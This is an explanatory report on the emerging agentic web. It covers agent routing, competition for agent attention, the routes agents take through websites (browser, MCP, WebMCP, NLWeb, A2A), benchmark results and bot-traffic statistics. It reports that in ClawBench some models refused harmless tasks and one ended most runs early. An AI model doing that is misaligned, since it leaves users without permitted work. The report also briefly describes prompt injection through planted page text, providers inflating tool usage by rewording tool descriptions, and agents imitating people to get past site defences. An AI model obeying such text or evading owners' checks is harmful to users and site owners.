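Yang and colleagues also expect single agents to give way to groups that divide up a task. One of their examples is AutoGen, in which a planner, an executor and a critic exchange messages. De Santana and Cortiz cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, whose team of agents outperformed a single agent by 90 per cent on open-ended research. But a single agent used four times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a chatbot, and teams used up to fifteen times as many. Because of this expense, a team makes sense only for valuable tasks.

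The agents in such a team have one owner and one goal, but the survey's Agentic Web also needs agents from different organisations to work together. Jane's agent is looking for a good table at a low price, while the restaurant's agent may be trying to fill the table by the kitchen door. Somebody also has to keep track of who owes what when one agent passes paid work to another. Yang and colleagues think the Agentic Web can't work economically without a way to do this.

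In *Agent-centric Information Access*, Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) imagine millions of expert models, each trained on specialist or private data, and ask how a user's agent should choose among them. The agent would estimate what each expert is good at, send the query to a few of them and combine their answers. Federated search already queries several databases and merges the results in a similar way, but it can choose databases using statistics about their contents. An expert model may disclose nothing about its training data, so the agent has to judge it by its earlier answers.

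Querying an expert can cost money, so Kanoulas and colleagues suggest starting with cheap or free ones and paying for others only when necessary. The agent also needs a way to present disagreements, because merging two conflicting answers into one would hide a conflict the user needs to know about. Reputations also become outdated, since a medical model that was excellent in 2022 may lack information about a treatment from 2024.

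A dishonest expert could also answer well until it had a good reputation and then give some false answers, or a group of experts could cite one another to appear authoritative. If providers could pay for visibility, Kanoulas and colleagues fear a "winner-takes-all scenario" in which the best-funded models crowd out smaller and possibly more accurate ones.

Their proposal became a competition at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Thousands of real experts don't yet exist, so the organisers simulated 1,131 of them. All used the same language model, but each could consult only its own cluster of web pages, on a subject such as cinema or finance. Six teams used the experts' past answers to rank all the experts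 for each new question. The highest score was 0.174, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards placing the best experts near the top of the first ten.

That low score rests on very little data. NIST's assessors wrote 50 test questions, but only 16 drew a useful answer from any expert. The assessors had also planned to judge the answers themselves, but GPT-5 did it instead. One team found that an expert's general record predicted its performance better than features of the question did. If that held more widely, matching questions to specialists would matter less than the proposal assumes. The experts differed only in their documents, so the test was closer to federated search than to a market of rival models. None of the experts tried to influence whether it was chosen, either.

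Choosing among agents was a known problem in ordinary software too. According to *Towards Generalized Routing* (2025), language models assigned requests to the right agent far more accurately than older methods did, but still struggled when there were many agents.

### Competing to be chosen by agents

If agents choose services, services have a reason to compete for agents, which Yang and colleagues call the agent attention economy. In their survey, they forecast that tools, services and other agents will compete for invocation, meaning being called on by an agent during a task, much as websites once competed for people's clicks. A restaurant that wanted Jane's business would try to rank high in whatever directory her agent consults, and would worry less about attracting her attention directly. Yang and colleagues expect these directories to develop adverts, recommendation engines for agents,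 referrals between agents and perhaps auctions for the top positions. They present this as a reasonable hypothesis and have no data on it.

Such directories are already getting crowded. De Santana and Cortiz mention an evaluation of MCP services that found 755 name clashes among tools under the term "search". An agent that can't tell tools apart by name has to rely on their descriptions, which the tools' providers write.

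*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested how much those descriptions matter. The researchers had language models choose between tools with their original descriptions and the same tools with edited ones. Some edits made the description longer, and others added an example of how to use the tool. Combining several edits gave a tool more than eleven times the usage of its original with both models in that test. Further tests compared the edits with one another across ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Newer models may be less affected by such edits, but in 2025, at least, a provider could get agents to use its tool much more often without improving the service.

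*The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026) is more optimistic. It predicts a "preference economy", in which firms succeed by matching what an agent has inferred about its user's wishes. An agent that prefers the longer description doesn't fit this forecast, because it isn't choosing by those wishes. A better agent could ignore the wording and compare prices, reviews and past results. Users would presumably want such an agent, but the company that supplies it might not if it earned money from sponsored placement. Selling Jane's choice of restaurant would breach the W3C's duty of loyalty, though that duty isn't binding.

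Something also has to replace the click, which advertisers paid for and search engines used to learn which results people found useful. The survey's main replacement is the number of times agents invoke a service, which is a poor substitute for both uses. A service that charged for every call would earn more from an agent that kept repeating its queries, as many in the DeepResearchGym logs did. A call also shows only that the agent chose the service, not whether the answer helped.

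Agents leave no direct trace of which results they found useful, so Ning, Long and colleagues checked whether the new words in each query had appeared in results the agent had already received. On average, 54 per cent of these words had. This suggests that agents pick up terms from what they read, though the method misses paraphrases, and a word can match by coincidence.

Yang and colleagues also list successful task completion as a possible measure. It seems the best of them, because it is easy to tell whether Jane has a suitable table on Friday. But only her agent follows the whole task, so the search service and the restaurants would have to rely on the agent's provider for figures on how often they contributed to a success, much as websites today rely on platforms for figures on how many people saw their posts.

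### What the forecasts rest on

Most experiments in this literature test agents' abilities. Agents can plan, use tools and divide up work, and they have improved at all three. The boldest forecasts are about how everyone else will respond to agents. Yang and colleagues expect web pages to become active software agents and links to become channels through which those agents coordinate. That depends partly on whether businesses such as restaurants will pay for their own agents, which tests of agents' abilities cannot show.

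The economic forecasts have the least evidence behind them. According to *Holos* (2026), which describes a large multi-agent system, studies that include prices or reputations usually treat them as add-ons. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that control cryptocurrency wallets and pay for services themselves, and describes itself as the first large-scale empirical study of that ecosystem. It appeared in June 2026, almost a year after the survey described agents as independent economic actors.

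Much of the rest is analogy. Search and recommendation each produced an advertising market, so Yang and colleagues expect delegation to produce one too. But those adverts persuaded people to spend their own money, whereas an advert aimed at an agent helps the advertiser only if the agent lets it influence a choice made on someone else's behalf. Yang and colleagues also explain the mobile era by the flood of content and the limits of phones, and say little about who owned the apps and feeds. Much of the internet moved behind logins and into apps in those years, so one could just as well extend the same history to predict a closed Agentic Web.

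Even where researchers agree on a forecast, they disagree about whether to welcome it. Yang and colleagues expect agents to write more and more of what other agents read, in a "self-sustaining loop". *Towards an Agent-First Web* warns that the same loop could gradually detach the web's knowledge from human experience. Its main evidence is research showing that models get worse when they train on the output of other models. But an agent that reads a generated page isn't training on it, so that evidence is suggestive at best.

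The survey gives too little weight to agents that use the web as it is. Ning, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of WebAgents*, a separate team from the one that studied the search logs, reviewed research on such agents in March 2025. At each step the agent chooses its next action as follows:

$$a_t=f_{\Theta}(T,s_t,\{a_1,a_2,\ldots,a_{t-1}\})$$

In this formula $T$ is the user's instruction, $s_t$ is what the agent perceives of the current page, the earlier actions serve as short-term memory, and $f_{\Theta}$ is the model. Here a program can observe the state through the page's HTML, a screenshot or both. Ning, Liang and colleagues sort the research into three areas. Architecture covers how an agent perceives a page, plans and acts. Training covers the data and methods that developers use to improve the agent. Trustworthiness covers safety and robustness, privacy, and whether the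 agent copes with unfamiliar situations. None of the work they describe requires a website to publish anything new.

Yang and colleagues include operating human interfaces as one of two roles an agent can play. But they call reading a page's code and simulating clicks "outdated and brittle", and one of their core conditions is a standardised interface for machines. Agents can also get structured data without waiting for a site's owner to provide it. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) presents Unbrowse, a system through which agents share the callable interfaces they discover behind existing websites, and evaluates it on 94 live domains. Its premise is that many sites already have unadvertised machine-readable interfaces. Site owners may object to agents using them.

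Some work from 2026 focuses more on control. *Towards an Agent-First Web* criticizes earlier papers on protocols for treating access and interoperability in isolation and neglecting the economic model that open access would need. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, a review from November 2026, finds that earlier surveys concentrated on how agents work internally, how they collaborate or how they are evaluated. It adds governance, registries and gateways, where someone decides which agents and services may take part.

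The other neglected alternative is an assistant that deals only with partners chosen by the company that owns it. Such an assistant could score very well on Zhang and colleagues' formula, because its developers would know every booking system it had to use. It might therefore reach the target state more reliably than an agent working across the open web. Jane would get her table with a view, but her agent could never book a restaurant that had no contract with the company.

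## How does an agent use a website?

An agent can buy from a shop that has no contract with the agent's developer, because it can open the same pages as any other customer. The shop may also provide faster ways for agents to access it. To compare these methods, suppose Omar tells his agent to order a drain pump for his dishwasher, a DW-450 made in 2021, for no more than €60. An online parts shop sells two pumps for that model. Pump A costs €35 and fits machines made before 2019, and pump B costs €48 and fits later ones. The agent has to choose pump B and order it with Omar's address and card.

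*How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes two main ways for an agent to use a website. The agent can operate a browser or call an application programming interface (API), a set of functions that a service offers to other programs. Scraper developers have argued about this choice for about twenty years. WebMCP, a draft browser interface, combines the two by putting functions inside the page. With NLWeb and A2A, the agent can send a shop a request in ordinary language.

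### Driving a browser

In a browser agent's loop, a program sends the language model a description of the current page before each action. The description can take three forms:

| What the model receives | What it contains | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | A picture of the visible part of the page | Anything out of sight, such as the options in a closed menu |
| Page code, in a tree called the Document Object Model (DOM) | Every element of the page, including many that don't matter to the task | That a plain box works as a button, if only its styling and scripts make it one |
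| Accessibility tree | A shorter version that browsers produce for screen readers, with the type, name and state of each control | Whatever the site's developers labelled badly or not at all |

If the shop puts the year of manufacture in a closed menu set to 2018, a screenshot shows only pump A, at €35. The page code also includes pump B, but among thousands of lines about layout and tracking. Modern agents therefore combine these forms of the page, according to web.dev's developer guide *Build agent-friendly websites*. They take a list of controls from the DOM and the accessibility tree, then check it against the screenshot to see how the page groups them.

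Omar's order might go like this:

1. The model receives the shop's home page and returns an instruction to type "DW-450 drain pump" in the search box.
2. The program types the words, waits for the results and sends the new page to the model.
3. The model chooses the product page, opens the menu and selects 2021. The price changes to €48.
4. It adds the pump to the basket, goes to the checkout and fills in Omar's address.
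5. It either asks Omar to confirm or clicks "Place order".

The shop's owner doesn't have to build anything for this. If the agent operates Omar's own browser, he may already be logged in, because the browser stores the cookies the shop uses to recognise him. If the browser runs on an AI company's server, he has to log in there. Either way, the shop can't easily tell whether Omar approved the final click, so consent depends mostly on how the agent's developer designed step 5.

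Bad labels can make this method fail. Zecchini's firm, the consultancy MERJ, ran several models on 100 purpose-built tests and then on live pages. In one test, its researchers gave two buttons misleading ARIA labels, which screen readers announce but the page doesn't display. An agent told to save a document clicked "Cancel" first in all 25 runs.

The owner of a real site would probably never learn of such a failure. A customer who can't add a pump to the basket may complain, but an agent only tells Omar that it couldn't finish. If an agent retries a form eleven times, the site's statistics may show it as one customer who kept trying. MERJ began this research in November 2025, and Zecchini warns that a newer model may pass a test that an older one failed, or fail in a new way.

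Reading whole pages can also be expensive. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a 20-step task could cost about $40 with GPT-4.1. This assumes that the model rereads a million-token page at every step, at $2 per million tokens. That is close to a worst case, since developers can trim the page's code before the model reads it.

The figure was plausible, though. OpenAI's *Asana cuts model costs 76x in browser tests with GPT-6.1 Sol*, a customer story from October 2026, reports that the software company Asana cut its browser agent's average model cost to 47 cents a run. If that was a 76-fold cut, the earlier version cost about 36 dollars a run. Good engineering can evidently remove most of the expense without any change to the websites.

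### Calling a service's functions through MCP

With MCP, the agent doesn't need the page at all. The shop runs an MCP server, a program that offers a list of functions, and Omar's assistant includes a client that connects to it. The client first requests the list. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which specifies the inputs that the function takes. The model picks a function and fills in the inputs, and the client sends them in a format called JSON-RPC. If the shop offered a function called `find_part`, the request might look like this:

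```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_part",
            "arguments": {"model": "DW-450", "year": 2021,
                          "part": "drain pump"}}}
```

The server would reply with the result under the same number:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {"content": [{"type": "text",
                         "text": "Pump B, 48 euros, in stock"}]}}
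```

Another call would place the order. If the schema requires the year, the agent can't overlook it the way it might overlook a closed menu.

The shop has to build and maintain the server, and somebody has to connect Omar's assistant to it. For private functions such as ordering, the shop typically sends Omar to its own login page once and then issues a token to the assistant. The token can let the assistant do some things, such as order parts, but not others, such as change the delivery address. The assistant can also show Omar each call and wait for his approval.

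Omar may want to see the pump before he buys it. An extension called MCP Apps lets the server send back a small interactive page that appears inside the assistant. Salkever recommends it for choices that are easier to make by looking, so the shop could show Omar a picture of each pump's connector. Google's A2UI has a similar purpose, but the agent describes the interface and the assistant builds it from a fixed set of components, so no outside code has to run.

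The most obvious way MCP can fail is that the server lacks a function the agent needs. Lù and colleagues point out that web APIs offer far fewer actions than web pages, and the same can be true of an MCP server. If the shop's developers provided functions for searching and ordering but not for returns, Omar's agent would have to go back to the website to return a faulty pump. The shop may also refuse requests if the agent sends them too often.

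Connecting an agent directly to the internal API behind a website is riskier. Lù and colleagues warn that an agent with a powerful enough key could bypass password prompts and two-factor authentication, because those protections are in the pages the agent skips. An API designed for outside programs should have its own checks.

### Calling functions inside the page with WebMCP

WebMCP keeps the page and adds functions to it. The shop's developers write a script that gives the browser each function's name, description and schema, or they add a few attributes to a form that customers already fill in. An agent with the page open can read the list of functions and call one, such as `add_to_basket`. The function runs inside the page and returns a result, such as the new contents of the basket. As Nabors (2026) explains in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, it can be the same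 code that runs when a person clicks the button. This saves time because the agent doesn't have to send a series of screenshots or the page's whole code to a distant data centre.

The agent first has to find the shop and open the page, because the functions belong to one browser tab and disappear when it closes. If the shop offers functions for search and the basket but not for the checkout, the agent can still click through the checkout pages.

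Omar doesn't need to log in again, since the functions use his current session. But this also means that text planted on a page could get the agent to call a function with all of Omar's rights, an attack called prompt injection. The draft includes two labels that help with this. `readOnlyHint` marks functions that don't change anything, which helps the agent decide when to ask for permission. `untrustedContentHint` marks results that include text from outsiders, such as customer reviews. A method called `requestUserInteraction()` is supposed to let a function stop and ask the user, but the draft doesn't yet define how it works, and the group writing it is still discussing consent.

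As of September 2026, WebMCP was a Draft Community Group Report from the W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group. It was not a web standard, nor was it on the W3C's standards track. Chrome offered it in an origin trial, a scheme for testing unfinished features on real websites. The trial runs through Chrome 156. WebMCP also worked in ChatGPT's built-in browser. Microsoft helped write the draft but left the feature off by default in its Edge browser.

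The group decided only in May 2026 to begin an early review with the W3C's architecture, privacy and security groups. The WebMCP draft is still changing. In March its editors removed two functions, and a few weeks later they replaced a third. They also moved the whole interface to a different part of the browser's programming model. A developer who added WebMCP to an online shop at the start of the year has probably had to rewrite some of that code.

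### Sending the site a request in ordinary language

With NLWeb, the agent asks the site a question, such as "Which drain pump fits a DW-450 made in 2021?" The shop's software uses a language model to search the catalogue and returns a list of matching products as structured data. The agent doesn't need to know how the shop arranges its pages or what it calls its functions. But NLWeb is mainly for finding things, so Omar's agent would have to place the order some other way. *Position* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes NLWeb as a layer for retrieval and argues that the web also needs one for actions.

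A2A can cover the whole errand if the shop runs its own agent. The shop publishes a card, a short file that lists what its agent can do, where to send requests and how to log in. Omar's agent reads the card and sends a request to order the pump for no more than €60. The shop's agent opens a task and reports on its progress. It may reply with a question, such as which year the machine was made, and continue once it has the answer. The task ends with an order confirmation or an explanation of what went wrong.

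The shop has the most to do here, because it has to run a language model, pay for each answer and keep the answers accurate. A question about the public catalogue may not require a login, but an order does. The shop's agent also can't check directly that Omar agreed to pay €48, so it has to rely on what the other agent tells it. A payment system can provide that check, as Mastercard's did in the November flight trial.

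Two models can now misinterpret the request. The shop's agent might overlook the year and recommend pump A, and Omar's agent would be unlikely to detect the error because it never receives the rest of the catalogue. The shop's owner could also set the shop's agent to favour whichever pump earns the most.

### Who controls each route

| Route | Who decides what the agent can do | Who can close the route |
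|---|---|---|
| Browser | The agent's developer, within what the shop's pages allow a customer to do | The shop, if it can detect the agent |
| MCP | The shop, through its list of functions | The shop, or the assistant's provider by not allowing the connection |
| WebMCP | The shop, for the functions it declares | The shop or the browser's maker |
| NLWeb or A2A | The shop, whose own software answers each request | The shop, or the assistant's provider by not supporting the protocol |

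The browser route is the closest to the open web because it is the only one that works without the shop's cooperation. If one of the other routes closes, an agent isn't necessarily locked out. If Chrome dropped WebMCP, for example, Omar's agent could go back to clicking, as long as the shop still allowed agents on its pages.

WebMCP's backers also have their reasons to promote it. Nabors thinks Google and OpenAI have the most to gain from a web that agents can use easily, because each hopes people will go online through its products. She presents Shopify as an ally and Amazon as an opponent. Shopify's customers are merchants, who gain from any extra sale, whereas Amazon earns money from adverts and suggestions that shoppers see on its pages.

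### The case for a separate interface

In a June 2025 position paper, Lù and colleagues at McGill University and the Mila research institute argue that researchers have been solving the wrong problem by training agents to use interfaces that suit people or developers. Screenshots leave out information, page code includes too much, and APIs offer too few actions. A method that works on one version of a site may also fail on the next. For example, if a company rewrites a page's code without changing its appearance, customers won't notice, but an agent that reads the code has to start again.

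They propose an Agentic Web Interface (AWI), which a site would provide for agents alongside its pages for people. They deliberately offer no prototype, because they expect website developers, researchers and users to design it together. Instead, they give six principles:

1. An AWI should be standardised, with the same structure and actions across sites.
2. It should be human-centric. A person should be able to pause the agent and change the task halfway through.
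3. It should be safe, with access controls and defences against malicious agents, malicious content and catastrophic mistakes.
4. It should use optimal representations, which give the agent everything it needs for the task and nothing else.
5. It should be efficient to host, so that visits from agents don't increase the site's total computing load.
6. It should be developer-friendly, because the site's own developers will have to build and maintain it.

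At Omar's parts shop, an AWI might have the same search and order functions as every other shop. It could send the agent small pictures of the pumps first and larger ones only on request. The agent could use Omar's card without seeing its number, and would need his explicit confirmation before doing anything destructive, such as deleting his account. At busy times, agents would wait in a queue so that the site stayed fast for people. Lù and colleagues see the lighter load on the site as a reason for owners to adopt AWIs. They dislike the usual alternative, CAPTCHAs, because these puzzles become harder for people as agents get better at solving them.

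MCP already provides some of this, but Lù and colleagues give two reasons why it isn't enough. First, each service chooses its own functions. To fetch a file, GitHub's MCP server requires an owner and a repository, while GitLab's may require a project number. Second, they argue that MCP can't keep track of a task because JSON-RPC treats every request separately. To sort a list of white shoes by price, an agent has to request the whole list again.

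A shop can address the objection about tracking by storing the list or basket on its own server and giving the agent a reference number to include in the next call. Differences between services also matter less now that a language model can read each function's description, although an agent will make fewer mistakes if it can rely on the same functions everywhere.

Jiang and colleagues make the narrower proposal of replacing clicks and keystrokes with "Web Verbs", actions with defined types of input and output. They argue that clicks and keystrokes are brittle, inefficient and hard to verify. The last of these may be their best argument. Omar can't easily work out which pump his agent ordered from a record of where it clicked, but he can if the record shows an `order` action with "pump B" as its input.

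### How well agents handle pages made for people

How much agents need a separate interface depends partly on how well they manage without one. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents still did badly on real websites in April 2026. It tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, such as buying things, booking appointments and applying for jobs, across 144 live sites. Most earlier tests had used copies of websites or only asked agents to look things up.

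Testing an agent on live shops would normally produce real orders. So for each task, a person first worked through the site and identified the final request that would submit the order or application. When an agent sent that request, the test software recorded its contents and blocked it before it reached the site. Another AI model then judged the agent's run by comparing it with the person's. Human reviewers agreed with its verdicts in 93 per cent of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85 per cent of runs by GPT-5.4.

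| Model | Tasks passed | Average model cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 7.51 dollars |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 1.02 dollars |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 0.64 dollars |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 1.55 dollars |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 1.68 dollars |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 3.34 dollars |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 1.91 dollars |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 0.11 dollars |

All eight models failed the same 68 tasks, and at least one model failed each of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 browser actions in runs that passed and 120 in runs that failed, often because it kept retrying a page that blocks bots. Six of the models also had many runs that reached the final confirmation and stopped there.

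Some of those runs may reflect caution more than inability. An agent that stops before "Place order" is doing what many users would want, but the test had nobody to approve the purchase. Some models also refused harmless tasks because of their safety rules. GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its 153 runs early, so its 6.5 per cent may be a poor measure of how well it can read a page. The scores also depend on the software that connected the models to the browser, which was the same for all eight.

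Those models are now old. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it can work across websites and desktop programs much as a person does, without a special connection to each one. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, it scored 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. On Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, Astra and improved agent software from OpenAI finished tasks 1.9 times as fast as the earlier set-up. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced two more models with better computer use.

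OSWorld 2.0 and ClawBench measure different things, so the difference between 33 and 73 per cent doesn't measure progress. OSWorld also covers desktop software such as spreadsheets, which doesn't block agents as some websites do. The newer results show that agents can now operate most of the interfaces people use, though they still fail more than a quarter of the tasks tested.

This progress has changed some people's minds about what agents need. *La web agéntica ya está aquí* (Huckins, 2026) presents the Agentic Web as already here. In the English version, published in *MIT Technology Review*, Huckins writes that agents can navigate the human web almost as readily as people do. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, told her that people had expected to build a bridge for agents, but "the AI agents just were able to cross the bridge already".

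Mollick seems right about reading pages and operating controls, the tasks Lù and colleagues thought agents did badly. But site owners won't necessarily welcome more capable agents, and many ClawBench runs ended at defences that owners had put up. An agent might get past some of these by imitating a person more closely, though the owners would presumably respond with stronger defences.

### Whether websites will build one

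Le Hegaret has a more practical objection to relying on separate interfaces. He observes that every major AI platform provides a browser or a way to operate one, although he recalls that the common expectation in 2025 was that agents would bypass the browser and use APIs and MCP servers. He also doubts that there will ever be as many MCP services as websites. Service providers keep relying on websites because browsers already solve several hard problems. They isolate sites from one another, handle logins, help people find services and check that a connection is secure. Most importantly, in his view, they let a person step in.

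The same objection applies even more strongly to an AWI, which would need a new standard as well as a new interface on each site. The Semantic Web failed partly because publishers had to do extra work for somebody else's benefit. Lù and colleagues hope that AI coding tools will make this work easy, which is more plausible now than when they wrote. If a shop platform like Shopify built in the functions, thousands of small shops might also get them without doing anything.

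API Evangelist (2025), a blog about APIs, argues that developers have long had the protocols and patterns to support autonomous agents, but companies chose not to prioritize them. If so, even a well-designed new interface could also fail because companies don't make it a priority.

Improving the existing pages may be easier. Zecchini found that many failures of browser agents come from the same faults in structure, naming and feedback that make a site hard to use with a screen reader. A parts shop that labels its year menu properly helps both blind customers and agents. MERJ advises companies on their websites, so it benefits from this conclusion, but it fits with how agents read the accessibility tree. Zecchini adds that accessibility is worth doing for disabled people even if it doesn't help agents.

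Some proposals would combine improved pages with new functions. *Towards an Agent-First Web* describes a layer for agents that owners could add in phases while keeping their pages for people working. Salkever also expects a second interface to grow alongside the human one. His example is the payments company Adyen, which now publishes its technical documentation in plain text as well as on web pages, so that agents don't have to extract it from the layout. Le Hegaret's position is compatible with this, since he thinks agents would benefit from clearer descriptions in addition to ordinary HTML.

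So the disagreement is more about whether agents should depend on structure than about whether it helps. Agents no longer need a separate interface for most tasks, but one can still make them cheaper to run, more reliable and easier to check. It also gives the site's owner more control. Lù and colleagues suggest that an AWI might be designed to allow an agent fewer actions than a person. At the parts shop, this limit could protect Omar from an expensive mistake. But the owner could also leave out the function that sorts pumps by price, and if the shop then blocked browser agents, Omar would have to sort the pumps himself.

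## How much agent traffic is there, and who pays for the pages?

A shop owner deciding whether to block browser agents would want to know how many of them visit, but published figures for automated traffic differ widely. Cloudflare, an infrastructure company whose servers stand between more than 20 per cent of websites and their visitors, reports in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that more than half of the traffic reaching sites on its network is now automated. Le Hegaret cites a much lower figure for the network of DataDome, a firm that sells bot detection, where AI accounted for only 1.7 per cent of requests in June 2026. Both may well be right, because only Cloudflare's figure includes bots unrelated to AI. Neither is a count of agents acting for users, since even the DataDome figure includes AI companies' crawlers.

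### What the headline figures count

Other companies that run or protect websites have their own figures. SiliconANGLE's *Fastly report finds bot traffic now makes up nearly a third* (2025) gives Fastly's, and *AI Bots Threaten the Foundation of Web-Based Business Models* (2025), published by Akamai, gives Akamai's. PPC Land, a marketing news site, has a more exact number for Cloudflare, and Le Hegaret cites Ruishu Information, a Chinese security company.

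| Network | What the figure measures | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | All bots, out of requests for HTML pages | June 2026 | 57.4% | PPC Land |
| Fastly | All bots, out of all requests | Third quarter of 2025 | about 29% | SiliconANGLE |
| Ruishu | Traffic driven by AI agents | Second quarter of 2026 | 8–12% | Le Hegaret |
| DataDome | AI crawlers and agents, out of all requests | June 2026 | 1.7% | Le Hegaret |
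| Akamai | AI bots, out of bot traffic only | 2025 | nearly 1% | Akamai |

Bots' share of web traffic depends heavily on which requests are counted. When a person opens a page, the browser requests the HTML and then the page's pictures, scripts and style files. A bot often requests only the HTML. Suppose bots open 60 pages and people open 40, and people's browsers request 20 more files per page. Bots then make 60 of the 100 requests for HTML, but only 60 of the 900 requests overall, which is less than 7 per cent.

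Most bots also have little to do with AI agents. They include search engines' crawlers, price scrapers and attack tools. According to TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025*, AI bots made an average of 4.2 per cent of requests for HTML pages on Cloudflare's network in 2025, less than Google's main crawler alone. Bots unrelated to AI made about half, more than people did.

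That makes the 2026 milestone less impressive. Fortune (2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had predicted in March that bots would not pass the halfway mark until the end of 2027. They passed it more than a year early. But if other bots were already ahead of people in 2025, the date of the crossover depends heavily on how one counts. One commentator in an IBM article called the crossover "a bit of a shift, but not a seismic one". She said that scrapers and indexers have outnumbered people for a long time, and that Google's cached copies of pages probably hide some human visits. Sandi Besen of IBM Research added that one question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches, so a large share of requests doesn't imply an equally large share of what people do online.

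Some accounts treat all these bots as agents. In Semafor's *Cloudflare puts prices on AI scraping* (2026), a Cloudflare executive says that more than half of the company's web requests come from agents, and FutureCIO (2026) writes of "automated AI agents" in the same way. Cloudflare's figures support neither statement. PPC Land reports that training crawlers make up 50.6 per cent of total traffic and search crawlers 10.7 per cent, but these add up to more than the 57.4 per cent it gives for all bots. The two smaller figures are presumably shares of crawler traffic.

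Growth rates are even easier to misread. According to Cloudflare figures cited by Le Hegaret, daily requests from AI agents rose by more than 1,700 per cent, or at least 18-fold, in the year to September 2026. HUMAN Security, another firm that sells bot detection, found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851 per cent, or almost 80-fold, in a year. If agents started at one request in 10,000, an 18-fold increase in their share would still leave it below a fifth of one per cent. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, which covers HUMAN's data for 2025, describes agents' share after that growth as tiny.

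These companies all sell ways to detect, block or charge bots, so they benefit from alarming figures. That is a reason to distrust their descriptions of the traffic more than their counts, since DataDome's 1.7 per cent is not alarming. A bigger problem for estimating agent traffic across the whole web is that each company sees only the sites that use it. Le Hegaret warns that the figures he collected are not comparable and underrepresent Asia and the Pacific. Ruishu's much higher share may reflect different habits in China, a broader definition of an agent, or both.

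### Training, answering and acting

An AI company may request a page for four reasons. A training crawler copies it for a dataset, with no user waiting. A search crawler indexes it in advance for AI search. A fetcher retrieves it because somebody has just asked a question. An agent acting for a user may open it to compare products or place an order.

HUMAN Security's *The CISO's Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic* lists the ten programs that made the most AI requests on its network in 2025. Grouped by their main purpose, they divide as follows:

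| Purpose | Programs | Share of AI traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting training data | GPTBot, Meta-ExternalAgent, ClaudeBot | 44.5% |
| Fetching pages to answer a user | ChatGPT-User | 31.8% |
| Indexing pages for AI search | OAI-SearchBot, PerplexityBot, Claude-SearchBot | 21.7% |
| Indexing for businesses' own AI services | Google-CloudVertexBot | 1.4% |
| Acting for a user in a browser | Comet, ChatGPT Agent | 0.6% |

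The category names in HUMAN's other publications don't quite match these purposes. Fortune cites the firm as saying that "training crawlers" make up 67.5 per cent of AI traffic. The three training programs in the table account for only 44.5 per cent, but adding both kinds of indexing brings the total to 67.6 per cent, so HUMAN seems to have counted search indexers as training crawlers. The difference matters a lot to publishers because indexers, unlike training crawlers, may send them readers.

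Agent traffic is even harder to measure. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*, an executive at HUMAN said that about 2 per cent of the online traffic the company observed came from agentic behaviour. The two agents in the table make up 0.6 per cent of AI traffic, which is itself only part of online traffic. He may have meant 2 per cent of AI traffic, or HUMAN may include many smaller agents in its total. DataDome uses the term more loosely, describing "AI agents" as crawling and indexing websites as well as interacting with them.

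Cloudflare's figures for training also depend on what is counted. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Cloudflare's Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, puts training at 52 per cent of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22 per cent in spring 2025. PPC Land cites earlier Cloudflare data in which training was nearly 80 per cent of AI bot activity in September 2025. The 52 per cent figure is a share of requests from all the crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify. More than 36 per cent of those requests came from "mixed-use" crawlers, which collect pages for search, agents and training at once. In the September data, requests prompted by users were 2 per cent of AI bot activity, against 31.8 per cent for ChatGPT-User alone on HUMAN's network. The two figures come from different sets of sites, but a gap that large suggests nobody has a reliable figure for the web as a whole.

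Better counting may not solve this. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that a server can detect the intermediary but not the person behind it. A thousand requests from an assistant's data centre could be on behalf of a thousand customers or only one. Other bots pose as AI agents, and DataDome's *State of Bot & Agent Security Report, 2026* (2026) found that such spoofing rose 45 per cent between February and July.

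### What agents do on the sites they visit

HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) gives the most detailed figures for agents alone, leaving out ordinary crawlers. In June 2026, Perplexity's Comet browser generated 47.6 per cent of agent traffic, Anthropic's Claude 20.8 per cent, OpenAI's Atlas browser 16.5 per cent and its ChatGPT Agent 7.0 per cent. Online shops received 43.8 per cent of the traffic, media sites 41.3 per cent and travel sites 13.5 per cent. HUMAN identifies agents by their behaviour, the names they send, and information from the companies that run them or the sites they visit. People can also browse by hand in Comet, so its share depends on how well HUMAN separates their visits from the agent's.

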